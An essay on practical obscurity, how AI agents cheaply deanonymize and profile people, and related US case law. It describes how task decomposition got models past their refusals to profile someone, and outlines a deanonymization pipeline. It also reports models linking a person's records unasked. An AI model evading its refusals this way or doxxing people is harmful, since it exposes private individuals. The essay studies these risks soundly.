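# Practical obscurity when investigating anyone costs almost nothing

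## What is practical obscurity?

Practical obscurity is the protection information has when it is lawfully available but hard to find, link to a particular person, or interpret. The phrase entered American law through a 1989 Supreme Court decision on criminal records, and writers on privacy now apply it to much of the information people leave online. Obscure information stays out of sight because, for nearly everyone, looking for it takes more effort than it is worth. AI agents that can search the web, read what they find and write it up are now removing much of that effort.

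Denise Pratt, an invented example, is forty-four and works at the front desk of a dental practice. In 2011 a landlord sued her for three months' rent. They settled, and the complaint has been in a box at the county courthouse since. Between 2012 and 2016 she wrote about three hundred posts on a forum for people trying to drink less, under the nickname "heronlake". A local running club's website has a photo from a New Year's Day race, with a woman in a yellow jacket at the edge of the frame and the caption "Denise".

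Denise hid none of this. Anyone may ask the clerk for the file, read the forum or open the club's page. Yet her employer, her neighbours and the man she has been seeing since spring know nothing about the rent or the drinking, because finding out would be tedious. To learn about the rent, they would have to suspect that a lawsuit existed, work out which courthouse held the papers and go there during working hours. To learn about the drinking, they would have to know that heronlake was Denise, or read three hundred posts closely enough to guess. The rent and the drinking are lapses, meaning past acts, statements or minor breaches that would embarrass or harm an ordinary person if they became known.

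### Secret, confidential and obscure

A secret is information that its holder keeps from everyone, or everyone outside a small circle. Confidential information has been shared with someone who has a duty not to pass it on, as when Denise told her doctor about her drinking. What she told the forum is neither secret nor confidential. Thousands of strangers may have read it without knowing who she is, but nobody who knows her has read it.

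Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Frederic Stutzman, an information scientist, worked out this third category most fully. In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) describe confidentiality, in its extreme form, as a complete bar on spreading the information, and anonymity as a complete inability to identify the person. Obscurity is a weaker condition that lowers the odds that the wrong person will find the information or make sense of it. It can survive a large audience because it depends on the setting of the information rather than on how many people have seen it. For information that could do serious and irreparable harm if exposed, they recommended the stronger protections.

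*Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2015) answers the objection that people like Denise cannot complain when others read what they published. Offline, people discuss their marriages and health in crowded restaurants without inviting the world to listen. They are not being careless, because the stranger at the next table does not know whom they are talking about and will soon forget what they said. The law professor Daniel Solove made a related argument in *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'* (2011). He argued that people who say they have nothing to hide treat privacy as a kind of secrecy, and so miss every harm that does not involve exposing a guilty secret.

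The retort is partly right. Somebody has usually done wrong when a secret leaks or a doctor gossips, but obscurity may fail without anyone doing wrong. Someone who reads Denise's file at the courthouse is exercising a right that courts preserve for good reasons.

### Four things that make online information obscure

Hartzog and Stutzman define information as obscure online if its setting lacks one or more of four factors that people need to discover or understand it.

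They gave particular weight to search visibility. If Google does not index the drinking forum, a stranger can reach Denise's posts only by following links or knowing where to go. Search visibility comes in degrees. A site's own search box may find a post that no general search engine finds, and someone looking for a "John Smith" will need more search terms than someone looking for a rarer name.

The next is unprotected access, meaning the absence of passwords, privacy settings or encryption. This too varies by degree, since a password shared by five friends keeps out far more people than a setting that admits "friends of friends". A reader who had to log in can also guess that the writer expected some discretion.

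Identification is whatever ties the content to an actual person. Denise removes it by using a nickname, but she does not fully control it, because a friend who replies "well done, Denise" puts part of it back.

Clarity is whether an outsider can understand the content. Hartzog and Stutzman drew on the ethnographer danah boyd, whose teenage subjects had learned to write messages that meant one thing to friends and something duller to parents. The forty members of the running club know who "Denise" in the photo's caption is, but anyone else learns only that a woman in a yellow jacket has that name.

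In one of their examples, an invitation-only blog that search engines cannot see is close to completely obscure because it lacks search visibility and unprotected access. In the other, a Twitter account that anyone can find and read, but that shows only a first name and a blurry photo, is much closer to obvious, though it keeps some obscurity because few readers could tell whose it is. They set no fixed weights for the factors and wanted courts to consider them one at a time and then together.

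A Californian woman posted an unflattering poem about her home town on MySpace, an early social network, and a newspaper printed it. The court held that she had already made the poem public, partly because she had used neither a password nor privacy settings. Hartzog and Stutzman objected that this covers only one of four factors in obscurity. The court did not consider whether search engines could find the poem, whether she had posted it under her real name, or whether a stranger would have known which town she meant.

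The two of them doubted that the older phrase "practical obscurity" was much help online, because it grew out of physical obstacles such as distance and paper, but people now use it for online obscurity too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the protection that covers heronlake, which is the assumption that unmasking a pseudonymous writer is possible in theory but too costly to do broadly. The wider usage seems right, since a box in a courthouse and a nickname on a forum both protect Denise by making it more work to investigate her.

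However, the four factors differ in how much they depend on work. A good password keeps out even a patient reader, while a nickname or an in-joke keeps out only readers who cannot or will not piece the clues together.

### Aggregation

Aggregation means combining scattered facts about a person into a profile that reveals more than the separate facts do. In Solove's example, a shopper buys a book about cancer, which shows little more than an interest in the disease. The same shopper buys a wig, which people do for many reasons. Together, the purchases suggest that the shopper has cancer and is having chemotherapy. The Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* reproduces Solove's definition, in which the whole "becomes greater than the parts".

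The same is true of Denise's traces. Over four years, heronlake mentioned working at a dentist's, being sued by a landlord the winter after a divorce, and running a New Year's race in a borrowed yellow jacket. None of these remarks identifies her, but the club's photo shows a Denise in a yellow jacket at that race, the dental practice lists a Denise on its staff page, and the courthouse has a landlord's complaint against a Denise Pratt from that winter. Someone who combines all of these has carried out a re-identification, which is the linking of a pseudonymous account or a redacted text to the real person behind it. Because each trace can supply what another lacks, checking the four factors one document at a time will overstate how obscure a person is.

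A profile can also suggest things that are false. Solove imagines somebody who buys several books on making methamphetamine while writing a novel, and who looks like a drug manufacturer in the records. Denise's profile would read "drinker, did not pay rent" and would very likely omit that she settled the debt and that the last posts record two years without a drink.

### When is a search worth making?

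Hartzog and Selinger rest their theory on a claim about behaviour: when information is hard to get or to interpret, only people who find the expense acceptable will do the detective work. It is easy to turn this into a rule. Let *p* be the chance that a search turns up something useful, *V* what the finding would be worth to the searcher, and *C* the cost of investigation, meaning the money, time and skill it takes. The searcher goes ahead when

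*p* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose a landlord thinks there is a 2% chance that an applicant's past would change her decision, and that knowing about it would then save her $500. (The numbers are invented.) An investigation is worth 0.02 × $500 = $10 to her. She won't order one that costs $1,000, but she should order one that costs $3, which leaves her $7 ahead on average.

The difference is larger with a hundred applicants. At $3 a check, she spends $300 and can expect two findings worth $1,000 in total. If each check cost $1,000, the same two findings would cost her $100,000. At $3 she has no reason to check only the people she has doubts about, so she will check everyone, including Denise, whom she doesn't suspect of anything.

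By the same rule, a $1,000 search with a 2% chance of success is worthwhile only if the finding is worth more than $50,000, which limits such searches to litigants, political campaigns and a few very determined enemies. If the search costs $3, the finding has to be worth more than $150, which is low enough for many people with a grudge and some who are just curious.

Cheap searches can also make expensive ones worthwhile. Suppose a trip to the courthouse costs the landlord $100 in time and fees. The trip is worth only $10 for a random applicant, so she doesn't go. But suppose a $3 online search flags four applicants in every hundred, and half of those four have a damaging case on file. The trip is then worth half of $500, or $250, for a flagged applicant, so she goes. The paper files are as awkward to read as before, but they have lost most of their protection.

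The rule is a simplification, and it leaves out mistakes. If the search returns a different Denise Pratt, the landlord turns away a good tenant and may never find out. *C* also has to include things that software does not reduce, such as the embarrassment of being caught snooping, or legal risk. Hartzog and Selinger say that predictions about whom an obstacle will deter are probabilistic. An obstacle reduces the number of searchers but is not guaranteed to stop the most motivated ones.

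Nobody chose these obstacles as a privacy policy. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) made this point about court files. Searching paper records meant visiting the records office, making repeated requests to a clerk and reading for hours through what could be thousands of pages. Society relied on that drudgery to do what a statute might otherwise have done. Surden called such obstacles "latent structural constraints" to distinguish them from barriers that people build on purpose, such as fences. Unlike statutes, they can disappear quickly when a new technology arrives. The effect is much like that of repealing a privacy law, but no legislature votes on it. Surden also noted that these constraints block harmless and useful conduct along with the harmful kind, so the drudgery that protected Denise has protected swindlers as well.

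### Who searches, and for what

The value of a finding depends on who is looking.

- Employers want to know whether a candidate is reliable and whether hiring them will cause embarrassment. Hartzog and Stutzman cite a rule of thumb that a person's "online résumé" is whatever an average user can find in five minutes, which is a statement about the employer's patience.
- Landlords want to know about unpaid rent and damage. Denise's file is the sort of thing they look for, though a debt she settled fifteen years ago is weak evidence about next month.
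- Rivals, in business or politics, want something that will hurt. Hartzog and Selinger report the work of Rebecca Green, who described political groups circulating the names of petition signers together with their phone numbers, addresses and directions to their homes.
- Ex-partners may want reassurance about who now lives with their children. Some want an address that a former partner has gone to great lengths to keep from them, and for those searchers a dollar value hardly makes sense, because they will pay almost any price.
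- Journalists want facts that the public has reason to know, such as a builder's string of lawsuits under four company names. Those lawsuits are obscure in precisely the way Denise's is.
- Police want suspects, associates and evidence. They have always had the staff to investigate a murder thoroughly. A low price matters to them mainly for offences that never justified a detective's week.

Some of these searches do a lot of good. Hartzog and Selinger acknowledge critics, including Heidi Reamer Anderson, who think defenders of obscurity exaggerate the harms of exposure and undercount its benefits. The list partly supports her view, since obscurity benefits a tenant who has wrecked three flats, or a builder who has cheated thirty customers, at other people's expense. The cost of a search deters people according to how much they care and can afford, whether or not the search would do good.

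### Labour as the limit

Most of the cost in all these cases is somebody's time. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying by comparing two jobs for a private detective. A detective hired for surveillance reports where a person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports what the person said. The internet made surveillance cheap because phones, payment cards and websites routinely record movements and purchases. Spying stayed expensive because, although governments could easily tap phones, someone still had to listen to the recordings and work out what mattered. In Schneier's account, the need for human labour therefore always limited mass spying.

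He thinks AI removes that limit because it can summarise. A system that turns an hour's meeting into a page can also sort millions of conversations by topic, including past ones that somebody kept. He grants that these systems miss things and make mistakes, but replies that people do too, and that nobody can copy a human analyst a million times.

Schneier is writing about private conversations, whereas Denise's posts are open to anyone. The bottleneck is the same, though, and reading public posts doesn't require a wiretap. In *The Cost of Comprehension*, astral100 describes a small demonstration on the social network Bluesky, where every post is public. A user had an AI agent read about 2,000 of their own posts, and within minutes it produced a political profile with topics and representative quotations. Anyone could have compiled the same profile earlier, but nobody had, because reading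 2,000 posts takes hours. This is a single anecdote, with no check on whether the profile was accurate, but Lermen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from experiments on unmasking pseudonymous accounts. Their models used clues that a skilled human investigator would also have recognised, but reduced the cost of acting on them.

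## How cheap has it become to investigate a person?

An investigation can start with a name or with a pseudonymous account. A landlord has the name Denise Pratt and wants to find out about her, while someone who has quarrelled with heronlake on the forum has three hundred posts and wants the name of the person who wrote them. Researchers have measured what it costs to have an AI agent do each job, and it ranges from about $1 to about $100 a person, depending mostly on how much the searcher wants to know. Where they could compare the agent with skilled people, the agent was between five and eighteen times cheaper.

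### From an account to a name

Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public bios linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model condensed each user's comments into a description and removed the names, handles and web addresses that would have identified them in one search. The researchers then gave the description to an AI agent with web access and asked it to identify the person.

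The agent got 226 of 338 profiles right. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name in nearly all the other cases. Its precision, the share of claimed matches that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of true matches that it found, was 67% (226 of 338). Each profile cost between $1 and $4, and the team estimated that a dedicated human investigator might have needed hours for what the agent did in minutes.

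Reddit users were harder to identify. The agent found 13 of 25 people who posted in academic communities, and only 9 of 36 who had asked for résumé feedback in a forum for software engineers. Once direct identifiers are gone, people discussing software careers mostly write the same things.

In all these tests the researchers had anonymized the people themselves, but they also tried one group whose anonymity was real. The AI company Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask 125 scientists how they use AI in their research, and published the transcripts with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about past projects. It offered 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 correct, but they had no answer key and say they cannot fully verify the figure. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, ran a different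 agent on the same interviews and confirmed the identities of six scientists. In one case the agent found that an interviewee's remarks about research closely matched the wording on a public profile page.

### Matching thousands of accounts at once

An agent that browses the web investigates people one at a time, and Lermen and colleagues could not be sure how much of its success came from the search engine. They therefore built a second system, which compares two large collections of accounts in four stages.

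- Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and lists whatever might help to identify them, such as demographics, interests, writing style and details they let slip.
- Search: software turns each summary into a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar summaries get similar lists, and picks out the candidates whose lists are closest to the target's.
- Reason: a language model compares the target with this shortlist and chooses the likeliest candidate, or none.
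- Calibrate: the system gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the searcher ignores everything below a chosen threshold.

The main test involved matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a threshold where 99% of claimed matches were correct, the full system found 45.1% of the true matches. A classical method found 0.1% and the system's search stage alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model read and reason about the shortlist.

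That last comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, because the classical method needs tidy tables and a comment thread isn't one. The method comes from Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who showed in 2008 that they could link Netflix's anonymous film ratings to people's public reviews. Ko and colleagues compared the two approaches on Netflix's own data, where each had to pick the right customer out of 1,000 from a few noisy ratings. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked correctly 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the classical method (or 60.2% with a looser setting). Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, slightly worse than the classical method, and with eight ratings every method was above 97%. Language models can therefore be somewhat better than the classical method on structured data, but the classical method hardly works at all on ordinary prose, which is most of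 what people leave online.

The 89,000 accounts are a small pool by internet standards. When Lermen and colleagues enlarged the pool, recall fell slowly, by about the same amount each time the pool grew tenfold. If that trend held up to a million candidates, recall on the LinkedIn task would be roughly 45% at 90% precision. The estimate is about 35% for a separate task, in which the system had to recognise Reddit users from comments written at least a year apart. The Reddit estimate extrapolates from three measured points to a pool a hundred times larger than the largest one tested, and the researchers ask readers to allow it large margins of error.

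### Why the test subjects were easy to find

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked their account to their real name. The researchers needed such people because they could not check a guess about an account whose owner was unknown. But someone who puts a LinkedIn address in their bio probably never cared much about staying anonymous, and so wrote freely for years about their employer, city and side projects. Removing the names leaves much of that detail in place. Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, and that their recall figures may therefore be too high.

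It is hard to say how much too high, but other results give some idea. In a test with film fans on Reddit, the system had to match a person's comments in one film community with their comments in others, and it did much better with people who had written more. At 90% precision it found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned a single film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

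Whether someone can be identified also depends on whether the web has anything to match them with. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on the lives of real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions, so all of them had web pages about themselves. The best five of fifteen model set-ups named between 47.0% and 48.3% of them. Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, which cover office workers and artists as well as scientists, and could confirm only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second search used a weaker model and accepted a match only if repeated runs agreed on it. Still, a searcher in 2026 would probably identify closer to 3.4% of random members of the public and closer to 48% of people with public careers.

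Denise falls between the two. Heronlake's posts are full of detail, but very little on the web about Denise Pratt could confirm any of it.

### From a name to a profile

Her landlord has an easier task, since he already knows who he is looking for. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for this task. Given a full name and an affiliation, it searches the web, keeps a running list of facts, and uses each new fact to decide what to search for next. They tested it on thirty consenting computer scientists and checked every fact by hand.

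The advertised figures for a profile, over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, come from different runs. The version that cost under $3 used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and took about 21 minutes per person. It found 96 facts on average, 93% of them correct. A version with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about five minutes, found 70 facts and was almost as accurate. Human experts given the same task took about 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct.

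Chen and colleagues chose computer scientists, who publish a lot about themselves, as something close to a worst case. They then repeated the test with thirty volunteers of different ages and occupations, who judged the findings themselves. The agent produced about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. It inferred one volunteer's weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough income from the times and places of posts about cafés and restaurants.

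Refusals did little to get in the way. Asked to profile someone from memory alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro each refused 70% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the time. With web search switched on, refusals fell to zero for nearly every model. Gemini's "deep research" mode was the striking exception, as it refused every request. Yet the same Gemini model refused only 3% of the time inside Chen and colleagues' agent, which breaks the job into small steps such as scoring a search result or summarising a page. Each of those steps looks harmless by itself. (Whether AI companies could do better is a matter for later.)

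In the newest and most thorough test so far, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an agent write dossiers on consenting volunteers from sources that anyone can query online. They also compared it with professional investigators on intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. The agent did as well as the professionals at an eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study whose title means roughly "AI can already dox everyone", gives the costs as $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the professionals.

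The dossiers were more detailed and cost about $100 each. According to 爱范儿, the researchers profiled about 140 people, and the average dossier had 12,800 words and twelve photographs. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and 27% thought theirs contained something that could seriously harm them or someone close to them. One dossier included a home address deduced from a family's email domain, which contained an abbreviation of the street and the house number. Another gave the dates of two relationships and showed that they overlapped, which the volunteer had believed was well hidden.

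### Is it nearly free?

A quick check is cheap, but a dossier is much less so. The experts in Chen and colleagues' test needed 18 minutes, which costs about $15 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. The table also includes the two comparisons from the later study. The median guess among volunteers in that study was that their dossiers represented 30 hours of human work, or $1,500 at the same wage.

| Job | AI agent | Skilled person | Roughly how many times cheaper |
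|---|---|---|---|
| Profile from a name and affiliation (Chen and colleagues) | under $3 | $15 | 5 |
| Answers to intrusive questions (Paleka and colleagues) | $16 | nearly $300 | 18 |
| Full dossier (Paleka and colleagues) | about $100 | $1,500 | 15 |

The first row understates the gap, since the agent found about six times as many correct facts as the experts did. But it also overstates the gap, because someone who spends 18 minutes looking a person up tends to stop once they have what they need, and a landlord has little use for an eightieth fact about a tenant.

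The $12 saving makes it worthwhile for the landlord to check a random applicant, because the check was worth $10 to her and the two prices fall on either side of that. She still wouldn't buy the $100 dossier, because at her 2% chance of success the finding would have to be worth more than $5,000. People who buy dossiers at that price will probably have more at stake, such as litigants, companies hiring a finance director and obsessive former partners.

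Scale matters more than the price of one search. Looking up 1,000 applicants by hand would take a letting agency about 300 hours of expert time, or nearly eight weeks of one person's work, and cost $15,000. Few agencies would do it, and fewer could find the expert. The AI agent does it for under $3,000, and many copies can search at the same time.

The agents in these studies matched experts and professional investigators, whose skills Denise's neighbours lack. Lermen and colleagues did not publish their agent or their exact prompts, and according to 爱范儿 neither did Paleka and colleagues, so a neighbour cannot simply download them. But Wen and Li used a standard commercial search tool and told each model directly to identify the speaker. Two of their five best models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash, have weights that anyone can download.

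AI models sometimes link a person's records even when the user isn't trying to investigate anyone. Ko and colleagues gave models two small files about customers, one of them anonymous, and asked an innocent business question, such as whether people who write product reviews spend more. Exactly one customer appeared in both files. Claude 4.5 matched up that customer's records in 77% of trials, and GPT-5 did in 13%.

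Newer models also do the work faster. In Wen and Li's test, GPT-5 Mini identified 39% of the interview subjects, taking 127 seconds per interview with high reasoning effort. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra matched that score in 13 seconds per interview with reasoning turned off.

### Recognising a writer from memory

Lermen and colleagues considered whether training on Hacker News and Reddit might partly explain their models' success. They thought it could not fully explain it, because giving the models more time to reason helped considerably. But the latest models remember a great deal, and investigating some people no longer requires a web search.

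*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a single piece of writing, with no web access and no list of suspects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews, never made public, from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. When its stated confidence was 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time.

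The journalist Kelsey Piper had encountered the same ability in spring 2026. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she describes how Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished drafts and from something she wrote in high school. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that 150 words were enough. Semafor writer Tom Chivers was also recognised from a passage in his 2019 book, though this is weaker evidence because the book was already in print.

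Asking a language model who wrote a text costs almost nothing. Desai and colleagues used nearly the same prompt to ask whether an AI had written a text, and they paid $27 to run it on a thousand documents with GPT-6.1 Sol, or under three cents each. However, the method works only on people who have published a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar.

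So a professor who writes anonymous reviews should worry about this more than Denise should. A model that had read the drinking forum might recognise a new post as heronlake's, but someone would still have to connect that username with Denise.

### When the search names the wrong person

In the LinkedIn test, all 987 people had an account in the pool. Real searchers can't be sure of that. Suppose a tenant-screening firm checks every applicant against the drinking forum. Most of them have never posted there, and the system could wrongly link any of them to someone else's account.

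Lermen and colleagues separate two kinds of error. A wrong match happens when the target does have an account and the system picks someone else's. A false alarm happens when the target has no account and the system picks one anyway. If *π* is the share of targets who have an account to find, *w* the rate of wrong matches among them, and *f* the rate of false alarms among everyone else, then

precision = (*π* × recall) ÷ (*π* × recall + *π* × *w* + (1 − *π*) × *f*).

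Suppose the firm checks 10,000 applicants, half of whom post on the forum, with a system that has a recall of 0.45, a wrong-match rate of 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. (The two error rates are invented, and the recall is close to the LinkedIn result.) Among the 5,000 who post, the system correctly finds 2,250 and mismatches 100. Among the 5,000 who don't, it raises 50 false alarms. In total, 2,250 of its 2,400 claimed matches are correct, a precision of about 94%.

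Now suppose, more realistically, that one applicant in a hundred posts there. The system finds 45 of the 100, matches 2 to the wrong accounts, and raises 99 false alarms among the other 9,900. Only 45 of its 146 matches are right, or about 31%. The software is as good as before, but it has linked 101 applicants to someone else's drinking history.

The firm can raise the threshold and accept fewer matches. To get back to 90% precision without losing recall, it would have to cut false alarms to about 3 in 10,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a strict threshold would still find at least 9% of true matches at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That estimate deserves some suspicion, because they tested on only 5,000 unmatched people. At such a low base rate, 90% precision allows about one false alarm per million people. A single false alarm in the test would have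 been a rate 200 times too high, so the estimate depends on there having been none. If the true rate were one in 5,000, a test of that size would still produce no false alarms more than a third of the time, yet fewer than one in twenty claimed matches would be correct.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to trace anonymous chatbot conversations to the people who wrote them by comparing the conversations with each person's earlier ones. They linked at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of users in a collection of programming chats, but for at most about 10% of users in a collection of general chats. Both results came with a 10% false-acceptance rate, meaning the method wrongly matched 10% of people outside the comparison set to someone in it. At that rate, if one person in a hundred had a true match, only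 about 9% of the reported matches would be correct, even if the method found every true one.

Lermen and colleagues argue that error rates measured on easy targets should hold for ordinary people, though recall will not, because a careful system should be no more likely to guess wrongly about an obscure person than about a conspicuous one. Wen and Li's results by occupation offer a rough check. Counting only names given with high confidence, the models identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors, averaged over all fifteen set-ups. Of the names they gave for professors, 90% were right, against 48% for actors. These figures imply about six wrong names per hundred interviews for both groups. The argument seems to hold up, at least there, but it should not reassure people with little about them online. Wrong guesses about them are as common as about anyone else, but right guesses are much rarer,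 so a guess about them is more likely to be wrong.

A model's own confidence helps separate good claims from bad ones. For Wen and Li's six strongest set-ups, keeping only the "high" confidence claims raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. This was a favourable test, because all the subjects had public pages to find. When the right name was in the search results but the model settled on another answer, it named a specific wrong person about four times in five.

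### What still costs money

In nearly every case, the remaining expense is checking the results. Chen and colleagues stopped at thirty scientists because they had to verify facts by hand, about 8,000 of them for a single tool. The profiles they bought for under $3 contained, on average, about seven false statements among 96, with nothing to mark them. At one minute per fact, checking a whole profile takes over an hour and a half and costs $80 at $50 an hour. Running the search again is cheaper but proves less. In Wen and Li's first pass through the real interviews, the model gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but 60 of those answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. Wen and Li needed up to four runs for each named person to arrive at 43 matches they found credible. Four runs of a $4 search cost $16, about as much as the quick human search.

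A searcher can save all this money by not checking the results, and often will, because a mistaken identity harms the person turned away far more than the searcher. The cheapest searches are therefore likely to be the least accurate in practice, even if the software could be more accurate when used carefully.

Finding the right page is a limit too. In Wen and Li's test, the models gave the right name 91% of the time once it had appeared in their search results, but even the best set-up got it to appear in only 53% of interviews. Search engines also do not reach some sources at all. Paleka and colleagues confined their agent to what anyone can query online, which leaves out credit files, data brokers' paid records, locked accounts and private messages. A searcher needs a fee, a legal right or an accomplice to get these, even with a better model.

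Facts that exist only offline take as much work to find as they always did. An agent can read heronlake's complaint about being sued, but somebody still has to go to the courthouse to learn that Denise settled. But other people may post facts that a person has kept offline. One of Paleka and colleagues' volunteers found in the dossier that his father had vanished without trace from the family home, which most of his friends did not know. If the county scans its old case files and lets the public search them, reading Denise's will take no more work than reading her forum posts.

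## How far does the law protect practical obscurity?

In two situations, American courts treat the difficulty of finding information as a reason to protect it. A federal agency may refuse to give a stranger its summary of someone's criminal history, and police generally need a warrant to find out where someone's phone has been. Both rules restrain the government, so neither would stop Denise's landlord from using an AI agent to investigate her. If he published the court file the agent led him to, free-speech law would probably protect him.

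### The FBI's file on Charles Medico

In 1978 Robert Schakne, a correspondent for CBS News, asked the FBI for its records on four brothers named Medico. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described their company as a legitimate business dominated by organised-crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an association of journalists, then made the same request. Both used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records and requires the agency to justify a refusal.

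The journalists wanted any rap sheets on the brothers, the FBI's summaries of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI had rap sheets on more than 24 million people and normally kept each one until its subject turned 80. It refused the request, citing an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could be expected to cause "an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". After three of the brothers died, it released what it had on them, so only Charles's records were still in dispute. The FBI said it had no record of financial crimes by him and would not say whether it had anything else. The journalists asked only for whatever was already on the public record somewhere.

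In the D.C. Circuit's *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Department of Justice* (1987), the government argued that the same facts were much harder to get from local courthouses "as a practical matter", and that Medico had an interest in keeping it that way. Judge Laurence Silberman granted that a requester might not even know which courthouse to try. "We all cherish the notion that our past mistakes will be forgotten," he wrote. He thought the government's position attractive as policy but found no support for it in the Act. If a state had chosen to make its arrest and conviction records freely available, he thought any remaining privacy interest in them was insignificant.

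Judge Kenneth Starr at first agreed with him about privacy. Then the government asked for a rehearing, and an association of state officials who run criminal-record systems sent the court a survey of state laws. It showed that most states kept compiled criminal histories confidential even where the court records behind them were open. When the D.C. Circuit refused the rehearing, Starr dissented and admitted that he had been "wrong the first time around". He now thought that "cumulative, indexed, computerized" records raised very different issues from the papers they summarised. He also saw that, under the majority's reasoning, federal agencies would have to give anyone who asked their copies of birth certificates, divorce decrees and mortgages, since all of these are public somewhere.

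Silberman had a decent reply. The government had also argued that merely referring a requester to the right courthouse would reveal most of what the requester wanted to know. If so, he said, it hardly mattered that the FBI kept the facts in a different form.

According to the transcript of oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1988), the government's lawyer, Roy Englert, explained that local arrest records were mostly police blotters. Officers fill these in day by day, so they help only someone who already knows the date of the arrest. The FBI's file was indexed by name, so an arrest that might take weeks to find in the blotters would take only a letter to Washington.

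### The "vast difference"

In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), all nine U.S. Supreme Court Justices sided with the FBI. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven of them, used the phrase "practical obscurity", which he credited to the government. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect because every event on a rap sheet had once been public. Stevens rejected this as a "cramped notion of personal privacy". He saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. He added that if the summaries had already been freely available, nobody would have needed the Freedom of Information Act to get them.

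Stevens also drew on an earlier ruling about the Air Force Academy, which had posted summaries of cadets' disciplinary cases on 40 squadron bulletin boards, usually with the names removed. The Court had recognised that old colleagues might still identify a cadet from the other details. Stevens reasoned that if a cadet had a privacy interest in an episode that others had seen and "wholly forgotten", so did an ordinary citizen in an old arrest. He thought computers mattered because they stored information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80.

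Stevens judged the public's interest in seeing the file by the Act's purpose, which he held was to show citizens what their government is up to. Medico's arrests, if he had any, would reveal nothing about how the congressman had behaved or how the Defense Department awarded contracts. The journalists had no special claim to the file, because the Act gives everyone the same rights. If they could have the rap sheet, so could anyone deciding whether to employ Medico, lend him money or rent him a house.

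Stevens then went further than the case required. He held that privacy always outweighs disclosure when a third party asks for law-enforcement records about a private citizen and the records reveal nothing about an agency's conduct. Officials may refuse all such requests without weighing each one. The appeal of a flat rule is clear from the oral argument, where a Justice said "I don't like it" on learning that the Justice Department would decide what the public ought to know about a person.

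Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed only with the result. He asked what would happen if a rap sheet showed that a candidate for Congress had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier. In his view, the candidate had surely given up any claim to privacy about the conviction by running for office. This is a good counterexample to Stevens's rule. Limiting the rule to private citizens only partly resolves it, since somebody has to decide when a citizen stops being private.

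### What the ruling does not reach

Stevens was interpreting one exemption in a statute about what federal agencies must release. He said in a footnote that this was a separate question from whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy or had a constitutional right to privacy. The ruling did not seal any courthouse records, so a company could still send clerks from county to county to copy Medico's cases by hand and sell the result. The ruling also does not apply to Denise's rent file, because a county court holds it and the Act covers only federal agencies.

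The ruling also depended on the fact that, in 1989, nobody outside the government could easily make such a summary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that records of a person's past might be in any of fifty courthouses, and that each takes a clerk an hour to search. At $50 an hour, the search costs $2,500. If all fifty courthouses put their indexes online and an agent can check them for $3, the FBI's computer offers the searcher little that they couldn't already get. This worry predates AI agents. According to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition, Josh Gerstein argued in a 2011 Politico commentary that a national database run by the federal courts had already weakened the decision.

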